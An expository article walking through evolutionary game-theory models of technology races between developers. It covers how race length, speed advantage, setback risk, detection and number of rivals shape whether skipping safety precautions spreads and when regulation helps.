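# Safety regulation in technology races: how the length of the race affects individual incentives and social welfare

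## The race as a repeated game

In a technology race, several developers work towards the same advance, and whoever gets there first takes most of the gain. A developer that skips safety precautions, such as testing, audits or properly run clinical trials, saves money and moves faster but runs a greater risk of disaster. Regulators must decide how strictly to enforce these precautions. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when developers left alone would neglect safety and when that neglect leaves them all worse off. Some have studied whether it matters for safety rules if the decisive lead is two years away or thirty.

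Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) concluded in *To regulate or not* that the length of the race matters a great deal. They built a small model of a race between developers who copy one another's successes, and compared how the developers come to behave with what would earn them most as a group. When the lead can be reached soon, the model supports restraining risk-takers, but only over a middle range of disaster risks. When the lead is far off, the model favours more risk-taking under some conditions than developers choose by themselves.

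*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents the model as applying to any race whose winner gains a large advantage over the rest, not only to AI. Its examples are patent races, drug companies that might cut corners in clinical trials to be first with a cancer cure, and the race for a Covid-19 treatment, where the winner could also gain political influence. Three of its authors wrote in The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022) that there are in practice hundreds of AI races, with different objectives, some between companies and some between countries. On this view, race length depends on the objective, and a regulator may well face short and long races at the same time. The abstract of the journal version of the original paper, *To Regulate or Not*,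 calls the AI race "alleged" and appeals to the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that what people believe to be real has real consequences. A firm that thinks it is in a race may therefore cut corners even if it has no competitors.

### The rules

Two developers compete over a series of rounds, each representing one step of development. In every round, each developer either follows the safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and incurs the safety cost, c. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves s times as fast. The race length, W, is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach the decisive lead, so a developer that is always unsafe needs W/s rounds. If s is 1.5 and W is 100, that is about 67 rounds.

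In the 2019 paper, W is a fixed number of rounds. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues treat W as an average. After each round, the race continues with some probability, and a probability of 99% gives an average of 100 rounds. Developers in this version cannot know which round will be the last.

In each round, the two developers split a benefit, b, from the existing market in proportion to their speed. The first developer to reach the decisive lead also receives a one-time prize, B, which the two share if they get there at the same time.

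Unsafe work carries the risk of a disaster, which wipes out everything the developer has earned in the race, including market income. The probability of a disaster is the setback probability p_r multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe, so a developer that was unsafe in half the rounds faces half of p_r. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) applies the same model to networks of developers and makes this risk depend on how often the winner was unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which language models play a version of the game, points out that a developer that finishes behind therefore never risks a disaster and keeps its market income however unsafe it was.

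Detection is a milder danger. In each round, unsafe work is detected with probability p_fo. When that happens, nobody uses the product and the developer earns nothing from the market in that round, but it stays in the race and keeps its speed. Han and colleagues regard this as a simple form of regulation.

The worked examples below use the following values, most of them from the figures of Han and colleagues.

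| Symbol | Name | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| W | race length | 100 rounds (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | prize | 10,000 |
| b | per-round benefit | 4 |
| c | safety cost | 1 |
| s | speed advantage | 1.5 |
| p_r | setback probability | 0.6 or 0.7 |
| p_fo | detection probability | 0 unless stated |

A strategy is a plan for the whole race, and the main model has three. An always safe developer follows the precautions in every round, and an always unsafe one never does. A conditionally safe developer starts safe, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Game theorists call this last rule tit for tat, and it has a good record of sustaining cooperation in repeated games. Han and colleagues included it for the more specific reason that companies and countries seem to drop precautions when they see a rival pulling ahead without taking any. They acknowledge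 that other strategies are possible but use only three for simplicity.

### What one round pays

Each row of the next table gives the income of one developer in one round, before any prize or disaster.

| Own action | Rival's action | Payoff | No detection | Detection probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) · b/(s+1) + p_fo · b − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
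| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo) · s·b/(s+1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²) · b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Two safe developers move at the same speed, so each takes half the market, worth 2, and pays 1 for safety, which leaves 1. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, their speeds are 1 and 1.5, and they split the market in that ratio. The safe developer gets 1.6 and has 0.6 left after paying for safety, while the unsafe one keeps its full 2.4. Two unsafe developers also move at the same speed, so each gets 2 and pays nothing for safety.

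If an unsafe developer is detected, it gets nothing in that round and its rival takes the whole market. The safe developer's payoff against an unsafe rival therefore contains the term p_fo · b. In the last row, both developers are unsafe and either may be detected. Each earns something only if it escapes detection, which has probability 1 − p_fo. It then gets the full 4 if its rival is detected and 2 if not, so its expected payoff is (1 − p_fo²) · b/2.

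Without detection, unsafe work earns more than safe work in a single round whatever the rival does. It earns 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival is safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compares this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. The temptation is the same here, but within one round two unsafe developers earn more (2 each) than two safe ones (1 each). Any loss when both are unsafe therefore has to come from the disaster at the end.

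A high enough chance of detection makes safe work more profitable even within a single round. Once the probability passes about 0.43, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns more by being safe, because it so often gets the whole market. Against a safe rival, unsafe work earns more until the probability reaches about 0.58. The group later dropped detection from its model of short races, both in the paper on incentives and in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), on the ground that the remaining parameters are enough to explain the results. A few units of market income make little difference when the prize is large.

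### What the whole race pays

To compare strategies over a full race, Han and colleagues divide a developer's total expected earnings by the number of rounds, which is how race length enters the model. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, which adds B/(2W) to each one's average earnings per round. An always unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the entire prize in W/s rounds, which adds sB/W to its average. The safe rival gets no prize and earns only from its market share.

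The payoffs of the two unconditional strategies are as follows, with a setback probability of 0.6 and no detection.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Average payoff per round | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | B/(2W) + one-round payoff | 51 | 1.01 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | one-round payoff only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | (1 − p_r) · (sB/W + one-round payoff) | 61 | 0.97 |
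| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) · (sB/(2W) + one-round payoff) | 30.8 | 0.80 |

In the race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market's 4. When two safe developers compete, each earns 51 per round, of which 50 is its half of the prize. In the race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the payoffs are essentially those in the one-round table, with the unsafe payoffs scaled down by the chance of disaster. Han and colleagues call a race "early" when B/W is far above b and "late" when it is far below. With these numbers, B/W equals b at 2,500 rounds.

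Calendar time therefore has no direct role in the model. For developers who are always safe or always unsafe, a race that is ten times longer, for a prize ten times larger, gives exactly the same payoffs. The length of a race matters only through its effect on the value of the prize relative to the income available along the way, so a thirty-year race would still count as short if the prize were valuable enough.

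Averaging payoffs over rounds also rewards finishing quickly. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they finish in fewer rounds, so their payoff per round is higher. This convention matters when deciding what counts as social welfare.

A conditionally safe developer earns the same as an always safe one if its rival is safe or conditionally safe, since neither gives the other a reason to retaliate. Against an always unsafe rival, it is safe in the first round, falls half a step behind, and is unsafe from then on. It then moves as fast as the rival but never makes up the half step, so the rival takes the whole prize. In the 100-round race, the conditionally safe developer averages just under 2 per round, more than the 0.6 an always safe developer averages but far less than a share of the prize would bring. Its payoff has no disaster term, although it ignored the precautions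 in every round but one, which is consistent with the rule that disaster can strike only a winner.

### Best reply, risk dominance and collective preference

A developer's best reply is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff while the rival's strategy stays fixed. In the race of 100 rounds with a setback probability of 0.6, a developer facing a safe rival raises its payoff from 51 to 61 by switching from safe to unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, the same switch raises its payoff from 0.6 to 30.8. Ignoring the precautions is therefore the best reply whichever strategy the rival plays, even though an unsafe developer loses everything in six races out of ten.

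Suppose now that the setback probability is 0.7. An always unsafe developer then earns 45.7 against a safe rival and 23.1 against an unsafe one. Turning unsafe against a safe rival is no longer worthwhile, since 45.7 is less than the 51 earned by staying safe, but a developer that stays safe against an unsafe rival does as badly as before. The best reply is therefore to do whatever the rival does. Neither developer has a reason to change when both are safe or both are unsafe, so we cannot tell from best replies alone which of these situations to expect.

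Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to play either. At a setback probability of 0.7, an always safe developer averages 25.8 against such a rival and an always unsafe one averages 34.4, so unsafe work is risk-dominant. This is because a developer gives up 22.5 per round by being safe when it should have been unsafe, but only 5.3 by being unsafe when it should have been safe.

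The collectively preferred behaviour is the one with the higher average payoff when every developer adopts it, so mixed pairs are left out of the comparison. In both examples that behaviour is safety, which averages 51 against 30.8 for unsafe behaviour when the setback probability is 0.6, and 51 against 23.1 when it is 0.7. The risk-dominant behaviour therefore differs from the collectively preferred one in both examples, which places them in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. The comparison counts only the developers' payoffs, not the harm a disaster might do to anyone else.

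### How behaviour spreads by imitation

Han and colleagues do not assume that developers calculate any of this. They use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because people copy those who do well. Their population has 100 developers, who meet one another in pairwise races, and a developer's success is its average payoff over the rivals it might meet. From time to time a developer A looks at another developer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

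1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the average payoffs of the two, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly developers respond to a difference between them. This is the Fermi rule. Traulsen, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the function from statistical mechanics and derived from it an exact formula for the chance that a strategy takes over a population of any size.

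If β is zero, developers ignore payoffs and copy at random. At 0.1, the value used for the main figures in the 2019 paper, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more per round about 73% of the time, and someone who earns 30 more about 95% of the time. The probability never reaches zero or one, so developers sometimes copy a worse performer by mistake. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which uses the same function, equates the limit of very large β with best-reply behaviour.

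If developers only copied each other, they would all end up using the same strategy forever. The model therefore lets them occasionally pick a strategy at random, which biologists would call a mutation. Han and colleagues assume mutations are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next appears, so the population has at most two strategies at any moment, and usually just one. The probability that a single mutant takes over is called its fixation probability. When payoffs play no role, this is one in 100, the mutant's share of the population.

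The population moves between three uniform states (all safe, all unsafe and all conditionally safe), and the fixation probabilities determine how often it makes each move. The stationary distribution is the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. Han and colleagues use this long-run share as their measure of how frequent unsafe behaviour is.

Risk dominance predicts which strategy wins this process. The likelihood of an unsafe takeover, relative to a safe takeover in the opposite direction, depends only on the sum of the payoff gaps between the two strategies as the number of unsafe developers rises one at a time from 1 to 99, with everyone else safe. The sum counts every possible mix once, so the average mix is half and half, and in a large population the sum amounts to comparing the two strategies' payoffs against an even mix. According to the review *Stochastic evolutionary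 game dynamics* (2008), this link between takeover and risk dominance holds at any intensity of selection under the Fermi rule.

The prediction is about the very long run and can mislead about how soon anything will happen. In the race of 100 rounds with a setback probability of 0.7, unsafe work is risk-dominant, but unsafe developers do better than safe ones only once about 18 of the 100 developers are unsafe. With β at 0.1, the formula gives unsafe work roughly one chance in a thousand of spreading from a single developer to all 100. With β at 1, the value in the paper on commitments, the chance is less than one in a billion billion. The stationary distribution is almost entirely unsafe in both cases, but with β at 1, an industry that started out safe would stay safe for longer than any race could last.

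## Short races: why ignoring safety pays, and when everyone loses by it

When the setback probability is 0.6 or 0.7, imitation leads developers in a 100-round race to ignore safety, although all of them would earn more by respecting it. This conflict disappears at much lower risks, where developers earn more if they all ignore safety, and at much higher risks, where they come to respect it without outside pressure. Han and colleagues worked out the risk levels at which these changes happen. In a short race between two developers, those levels depend only on the speed advantage.

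### The two thresholds

In a short race the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the per-round benefit, so we can ignore market income and the safety cost. Payoffs then depend only on the chance of winning the prize, the time it takes and the risk of losing it again. The next table uses B/(2W) as its unit, which is the prize money each of two safe developers earns per round.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Payoff in units of B/(2W) | s = 1.5, p_r = 0.6 |
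|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 2s(1 − p_r) | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | s(1 − p_r) | 0.6 |

In the third row, the factor 2 represents winning the whole prize instead of half, s represents finishing sooner, and 1 − p_r is the chance of avoiding disaster. When both developers are unsafe, they share the prize, so the factor 2 does not apply.

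Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

With a speed advantage of 1.5, this threshold is 0.33. Unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time that safe developers take, so they could lose everything in one race out of three and still earn as much per round.

To find the risk-dominant strategy, we add up what each strategy earns against one safe and one unsafe rival. Safe work earns 1 + 0, and unsafe work earns 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which is 3s(1 − p_r). Safety is therefore risk-dominant when

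p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5 this is 0.78. The 3 in the formula comes from how the prize is split. Against one safe rival and one unsafe rival, an unsafe developer collects a total of one and a half prizes, while a safe developer collects half a prize. Before accounting for speed or disaster, unsafe development therefore earns three times as much prize money, so only a very high risk can cancel this advantage.

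Leaving out the market makes little difference to the thresholds. With all the terms included, they are 0.34 and 0.775 for a race of 100 rounds without detection.

### What regulation does in each zone

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones, which Han and colleagues call the innovation zone (below 0.33), the dilemma zone (0.33 to 0.78) and the compliance zone (above 0.78). The following table gives an example of each, with average payoffs per round for a 100-round race with a prize of 10,000 and no detection.

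| Setback probability | Zone | All safe | All unsafe | What imitation selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Innovation | 51 | 69.3 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | Dilemma | 51 | 30.8 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | Compliance | 51 | 7.7 | Safe |

In the innovation zone, a regulator who made everyone follow the precautions would cut each developer's earnings from 69.3 to 51 per round. The loss from this mistake grows with the speed advantage of unsafe developers. If they were three times as fast as safe ones, they would earn 136.8 per round at the same risk, but still only 51 if made to follow the precautions.

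The same rule helps in the dilemma zone, where it raises earnings from 30.8 to 51 at a setback probability of 0.6. In the compliance zone it changes nothing in the long run, because developers end up acting safely anyway. Han and colleagues see a possible use for incentives outside the dilemma zone when developers are still experimenting and do not yet reliably copy the most successful behaviour. Such incentives would have to encourage risk in the innovation zone and safety in the compliance zone.

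Within the dilemma zone, developers earn less as a setback becomes more likely, and they earn least just before the point where they start following the precautions. When the probability of a setback is 0.77, they ignore the precautions and earn 17.7 per round, whereas at 0.8 they follow them and earn 51. A somewhat more dangerous technology can therefore leave developers better off, because it makes ignoring the precautions unprofitable.

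Han and colleagues checked the zones numerically with 100 developers, all three strategies and a detection probability of 0.5. In the long run, always unsafe developers make up 100% of the population when the setback probability is 0.6 and 0% when it is 0.9. At 0.9, always safe and conditionally safe developers earn the same payoff, so which of the two is more common depends on chance. The pattern also appears when developers respond much less strongly to payoff differences, with β at 0.01 or 0.001 instead of 0.1.

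Even detection in half of all rounds moves the upper threshold only from 0.775 to 0.768. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which a developer that is caught loses its market income for many rounds afterwards, and found the same results in short races. In both versions the offender can still win the prize.

### The role of speed

Since detection has so little effect, Han and colleagues suggest that controlling the speed of development is essential in short races, provided the race is in the dilemma zone. Their formulas imply that slowing development only partially could make the outcome worse.

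| Speed advantage | Safety collectively preferred above | Safety risk-dominant above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The dilemma zone is widest when unsafe developers are only slightly faster. Any lead wins the whole prize, so a small speed advantage is almost as tempting as a large one, but it brings much less benefit when everyone has it. Suppose the setback probability is 0.3 and a regulator reduces the speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.1. This moves the race from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone. Developers still ignore the precautions, and their earnings fall from 53.9 to 39.9 per round, less than the 51 they would earn if all were safe.

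If the regulator removes the speed advantage completely, unsafe developers tie with safe ones and share the prize. Ignoring the precautions saves them only the safety cost of 1 per round. In the 100-round race, safe work then yields a higher payoff against any rival once the setback probability exceeds about 0.02. This sudden change depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. If a narrow lead earned only a slightly larger share, a partial speed limit would look better.

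A regulator would need to know which zone the race is in. Han, Santos and colleagues point out in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that even someone who knows how long the race will last must still estimate the risk and the gain from taking it, and that the data for this are usually missing early in a technology's life. They consider rewards and punishments much harder to get right here than in standard cooperation problems. In those problems the group always gains from more cooperation, but in a short race it loses from more safety if the risk is low. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), sanctions on all unsafe work reduce it in the dilemma zone but also suppress beneficial innovation at lower risks.

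### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

Han and colleagues ask which behaviour gives the group the highest payoff and which one tends to spread by imitation. They do not work out each developer's best reply, but it is easy to derive from their payoffs, and it gives a third threshold inside the dilemma zone.

If the rival is unsafe, a safe developer gets no part of the prize, while an unsafe one gets half of it with probability 1 − p_r. Unsafe work is therefore the best reply to an unsafe rival, except when a setback is so likely that staying safe and earning market income pays more. In the 100-round race, this requires a setback probability above 0.992.

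If the rival is safe, staying safe earns 1 and turning unsafe earns 2s(1 − p_r). Safe work is therefore the best reply only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(2s)

which is 0.67 for a speed advantage of 1.5.

Two well-known games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, help explain the race. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes both in terms of Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. The stag hunt is a coordination game, meaning that each player wants to do what the other does. It has the same equilibrium and a second one in which both cooperate, but the players have to coordinate to reach the second.

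| Setback probability | Type of game | Equilibria | Better for both | What imitation selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | No conflict | Both unsafe | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both unsafe | Both safe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Coordination game | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Coordination game | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both safe | Safe |

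The dilemma zone therefore contains two problems. Between 0.33 and 0.67, a developer gains by dropping precautions even if it is certain its rival will keep them, so a regulator would have to enforce safety for as long as the race lasts. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer drops precautions only because it fears its rival will do the same. Once a regulator got everyone to take precautions, no developer would gain by being the first to stop, so a temporary measure might be enough. The measure would need to reach most of the industry, however, because developers gain more from unsafe work again once a sizeable minority has returned to it.

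In the compliance zone, an industry that starts out unsafe could stay unsafe for the whole of a short race. At a setback probability of 0.9, both developers being unsafe is still an equilibrium. Each earns only 7.7 per round, but one that switched to safety alone would earn 0.6. In a population of 100, safe developers do better than unsafe ones only once there are at least 18 of them. With β at 0.1, a single safe developer has about one chance in 6,600 of converting an unsafe industry, compared with one in 100 if payoffs made no difference. Han and colleagues are right that safety prevails here in the very long run, but in a short race regulation could do a lot of good, even though this is the one zone where, on their account, it has no effect.

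Writers on the race to advanced AI disagree about which of the two games it resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do, is against a country's own interest. It rejects the case for racing, which it describes as resting on a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt. Both states would rather cooperate, but each should race if the other does.

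In the short-race model, either side can be right, depending on the setback probability. The two-developer game becomes a coordination game only when that probability is above 0.67, a very high risk. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a coordination game at a much lower risk. In its example, a state sees a 10% chance of losing control of the technology in a way that threatens human survival. At a setback probability of 0.1, the developers in Han and colleagues' model would race and earn more by doing so. They can lose only their gains from the race, so their worst outcome is earning zero. A state that could lose its own existence has reason to hold back at a much lower probability of disaster.

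### Why conditional safety does not help

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat can sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal in later rounds. The conditionally safe strategy cannot discipline unsafe developers this way in a short race, because its retaliation does not affect the prize.

The conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round and so loses the whole prize. Retaliating recovers only some of its market income. The retaliation hurts the unsafe developer very little, because its market income drops only from 2.4 to 2 per round, while the prize brings it 150 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster.

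Conditional safety does only very slightly better than unconditional safety. In the 100-round race without detection, conditional safety becomes risk-dominant against unsafe work at a setback probability of 0.769, compared with 0.775 for unconditional safety. Han and colleagues also ran the model without conditional safety and found much the same pattern.

This result depends on which strategies are available. Fernández Domingos and Han note that race models often omit a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move, and they add it to their own model. Against an always safe rival in the 100-round race, a developer using this strategy would gain half a step in the first round and keep its lead by working safely to the end. It would win the whole prize with one unsafe round, at a disaster risk of about p_r/100, and earn roughly 100 per round. No setback probability would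 be high enough to deter it. A conditionally safe rival would draw level in the second round by working unsafely while the other developer copied its safe opening move. With this fourth strategy in the population, conditional safety protects developers in a way that unconditional safety cannot, even in a short race.

### More than two developers

Han and colleagues extended the model to races between N developers. If all are safe, each gets B/N over W rounds. If all are unsafe, each gets the same amount s times sooner and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. N cancels out of the comparison, so the lower threshold is still 1 − 1/s.

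The upper threshold does change. For a group of N, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher total payoff when we count every possible number of unsafe rivals once, from none to N − 1. A safe developer gets part of the prize in only one of these cases, when all its rivals are safe too. Its total is

B/(NW)

An unsafe developer always gets something. It takes the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on down to 1/N. Its total is

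(1 − p_r) · (sB/W) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The sum in the last bracket is the harmonic number, H_N. Setting the first total above the second gives the condition for safety to be risk-dominant:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s)

For two developers, H_N is 1.5, so N · H_N is 3 and the formula is the same as before. For five developers, H_N is about 2.28 and the threshold rises to 0.94.

The best-reply threshold also rises. When all its rivals are safe, a developer that turns unsafe gets the whole prize instead of 1/N of it, so safety is the best reply only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(N · s). The next table gives all three thresholds for a speed advantage of 1.5. Han and colleagues derived the first and last, and the middle one follows from their payoffs.

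| Number of developers | Safety collectively preferred above | Safety the best reply to safe rivals above | Safety risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

More rivals widen the dilemma for two reasons. Han and colleagues emphasise that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. The temptation to ignore safety also grows, because a developer that turns unsafe when everyone else is safe doubles its share of the prize in a race of two, but multiplies it by ten in a race of ten.

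At a setback probability of 0.9, two developers end up safe in the long run, and each earns 51 per round in the 100-round race. Five developers facing the same risk end up unsafe, and each earns about 3 per round instead of the almost 20 it would earn if all were safe. As the number of developers grows, the compliance zone shrinks towards nothing, so a regulator can rely less on high risk to make developers careful.

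These results apply to developers who imitate success, and other players may behave differently. When language models played the race in groups of three to five, Pham and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour did not steadily rise or fall with group size.

### Disasters that also harm rivals

In the main model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risks. Han and colleagues also considered disasters that spread to safe rivals, in which the safe developer loses a fraction γ of its own earnings. This fraction ranges from 0, where the safe developer loses nothing, to 1, where it loses everything too.

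Changing γ does not move the thresholds for short races, whether there are two developers or more. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has very little left to lose in a disaster. In the 100-round race with a setback probability of 0.6, its income falls from 0.6 per round when γ is 0 to 0.24 when γ is 1, both negligible next to the 50 per round that each of two safe developers gets from the prize. The lower threshold comes from comparing a race in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe, and γ affects neither.

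γ has no effect on an all-unsafe race because of a particular assumption. In this version of the model, one developer's disaster can harm a safe rival but never an unsafe one. That is hard to justify for an accident serious enough to ruin a competitor who had done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that a disaster at either of two unsafe developers wipes out both, and that the two disasters are independent. Both developers then keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)², and unsafe work becomes less attractive for the group and for each developer. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone would run from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Regulation would then be justified at some risks that Han and colleagues assign to the innovation zone.

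## Long races: when the model favours more risk-taking

A longer race spreads the same prize over more rounds. In a race much longer than 2,500 rounds, the prize is worth less per round than the market, so developers depend mostly on income earned during the race, and finishing first matters less. Han and colleagues find that this can reverse the dilemma. In some long races, imitation leads developers to follow the precautions, although all of them would earn more if nobody did.

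### How the thresholds move

The next table shows how the thresholds change with the length of the race. Each entry is the setback probability above which the column's heading is true, calculated from the full payoffs with no detection.

| Race length (rounds) | Prize per round | All safe earns more than all unsafe | Always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe |
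|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The threshold for collective preference rises slowly, from about a third to a half, so unsafe work is collectively preferred over a wider range of risks. It rises only because the safety cost now takes a large share of what developers earn. Finishing early is worth less in a long race, which works against unsafe work because a group of unsafe developers gets less compensation for its losses from disasters.

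Conditional safety changes far more with the length of the race. In a race of 100 rounds it does little better than unconditional safety, because retaliation cannot win back the prize. In a race of a million rounds the prize hardly matters, and a developer that retaliates recovers nearly all the income it would otherwise lose to an unsafe rival. The threshold for conditional safety therefore falls from 0.77 to 0.25.

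When the prize is worth 1.1 per round, roughly a quarter of the market, the conditional threshold drops below the collective one at about 9,100 rounds. In shorter races, there is a range of risks at which developers choose unsafe work but would be better off safe. This range runs from 0.37 to 0.70 at 1,000 rounds and disappears near 9,100. In longer races, there is a range at which developers choose safety but would earn more if all were unsafe. It runs from 0.28 to 0.49 at 100,000 rounds and from 0.25 to 0.50 at a million. Han and colleagues place the start of this reversed dilemma at around 10,000 rounds.

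The threshold for unconditional safety, by contrast, never falls below 0.64, so it stays above the collective threshold at every race length. If developers could only be always safe or always unsafe, and nobody detected unsafe work, even the longest race would have an ordinary dilemma between 0.50 and 0.64. The reversed dilemma at low detection therefore arises only when some developers are conditionally safe.

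### The limits for a very long race

We can ignore the prize when the race is long enough. The payoffs below are for a race of a million rounds, with a setback probability of 0.4 and no detection. They still include the prize, which adds at most about 0.01.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always or conditionally safe | Always or conditionally safe | 1.01 |
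| Always safe | Always unsafe | 0.60 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 1.45 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | Conditionally safe | 1.21 |
| Conditionally safe | Always unsafe | 2.00 |

Two safe developers each earn half the market minus the safety cost, b/2 − c. Two unsafe developers each earn half the market and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore collectively preferred when b/2 − c is greater than (1 − p_r) · b/2, or

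p_r > 2c/b

A safe developer's share of the market is b/2, so 2c/b is the fraction of its market income that it spends on safety. With a market of b = 4 and a cost of c = 1, that fraction is a half. Developers as a group should follow the precautions if the chance of losing everything is greater than the fraction of income spent on them.

To find when conditional safety is risk-dominant, we again add up what each strategy earns against one rival of each kind. A conditionally safe developer earns b/2 − c against another like itself. Against an unsafe rival it copies the rival from the second round on and earns b/2. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) · b/2 in both cases. Conditional safety wins when b − c is greater than (1 − p_r) · b, or

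p_r > c/b

which is exactly half the collective threshold. The reversed dilemma lies between c/b and 2c/b, so its width also depends on how expensive safety is. Half of market income is a lot to spend on precautions. If safety took only a tenth of it, the reversed dilemma would run from 0.05 to 0.10, and a regulator would have to know the risk very precisely to be sure that a race was in it.

The same sum for unconditional safety, without detection, gives

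p_r > (4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)) / (b(1 + 3s))

or 0.64 with the usual values.

The speed advantage, s, appears only in this last formula. Speed affects market shares only when one developer stays slower than the other. An always safe developer stays slower than an always unsafe one, but a conditionally safe developer matches its rival's speed after one round. The threshold for unconditional safety rises from 0.53 to 0.80 as s goes from 1.1 to 3, so Han and colleagues' statement that speed has no influence on the zones in long races is correct only for the collective and conditional thresholds.

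### Detection takes over from speed

Detection barely changes developers' choices in a short race, but in a long race almost all income comes from the market, so losing a round of sales is a significant penalty. Detection also reduces what a group of unsafe developers earns, because when two competitors are caught in the same round, no one collects that round's income.

With detection, the collective threshold becomes

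p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²))

and the conditional one is still half of it. The next table gives the long-race limits for a speed advantage of 1.5. "Any" means that the statement holds at every setback probability.

| Detection probability | All safe earns more above | Always safe is risk-dominant above | Conditionally safe is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
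| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Any | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | Any | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | Any | Any | Any |

Developers that are always safe gain most from detection. They take the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is caught, whereas a conditionally safe developer has usually switched to unsafe work and may be caught too. Against unsafe rivals, unconditional safety is a better defence than conditional safety only when the probability of detection exceeds about 0.38.

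Han and colleagues simulated the long race with a setback probability of 0.4, 100 developers and weak selection (β = 0.1). Developers who are always unsafe make up 13% of the population in the long run when the detection probability is 0.1, and 0% when it is 0.9. Their formulas also show that the low-detection population spends about 70% of the time with everyone conditionally safe and 17% with everyone always safe. It drifts between these two states by chance. When everyone is always safe, unsafe developers can take over, and conditionally safe developers then replace them.

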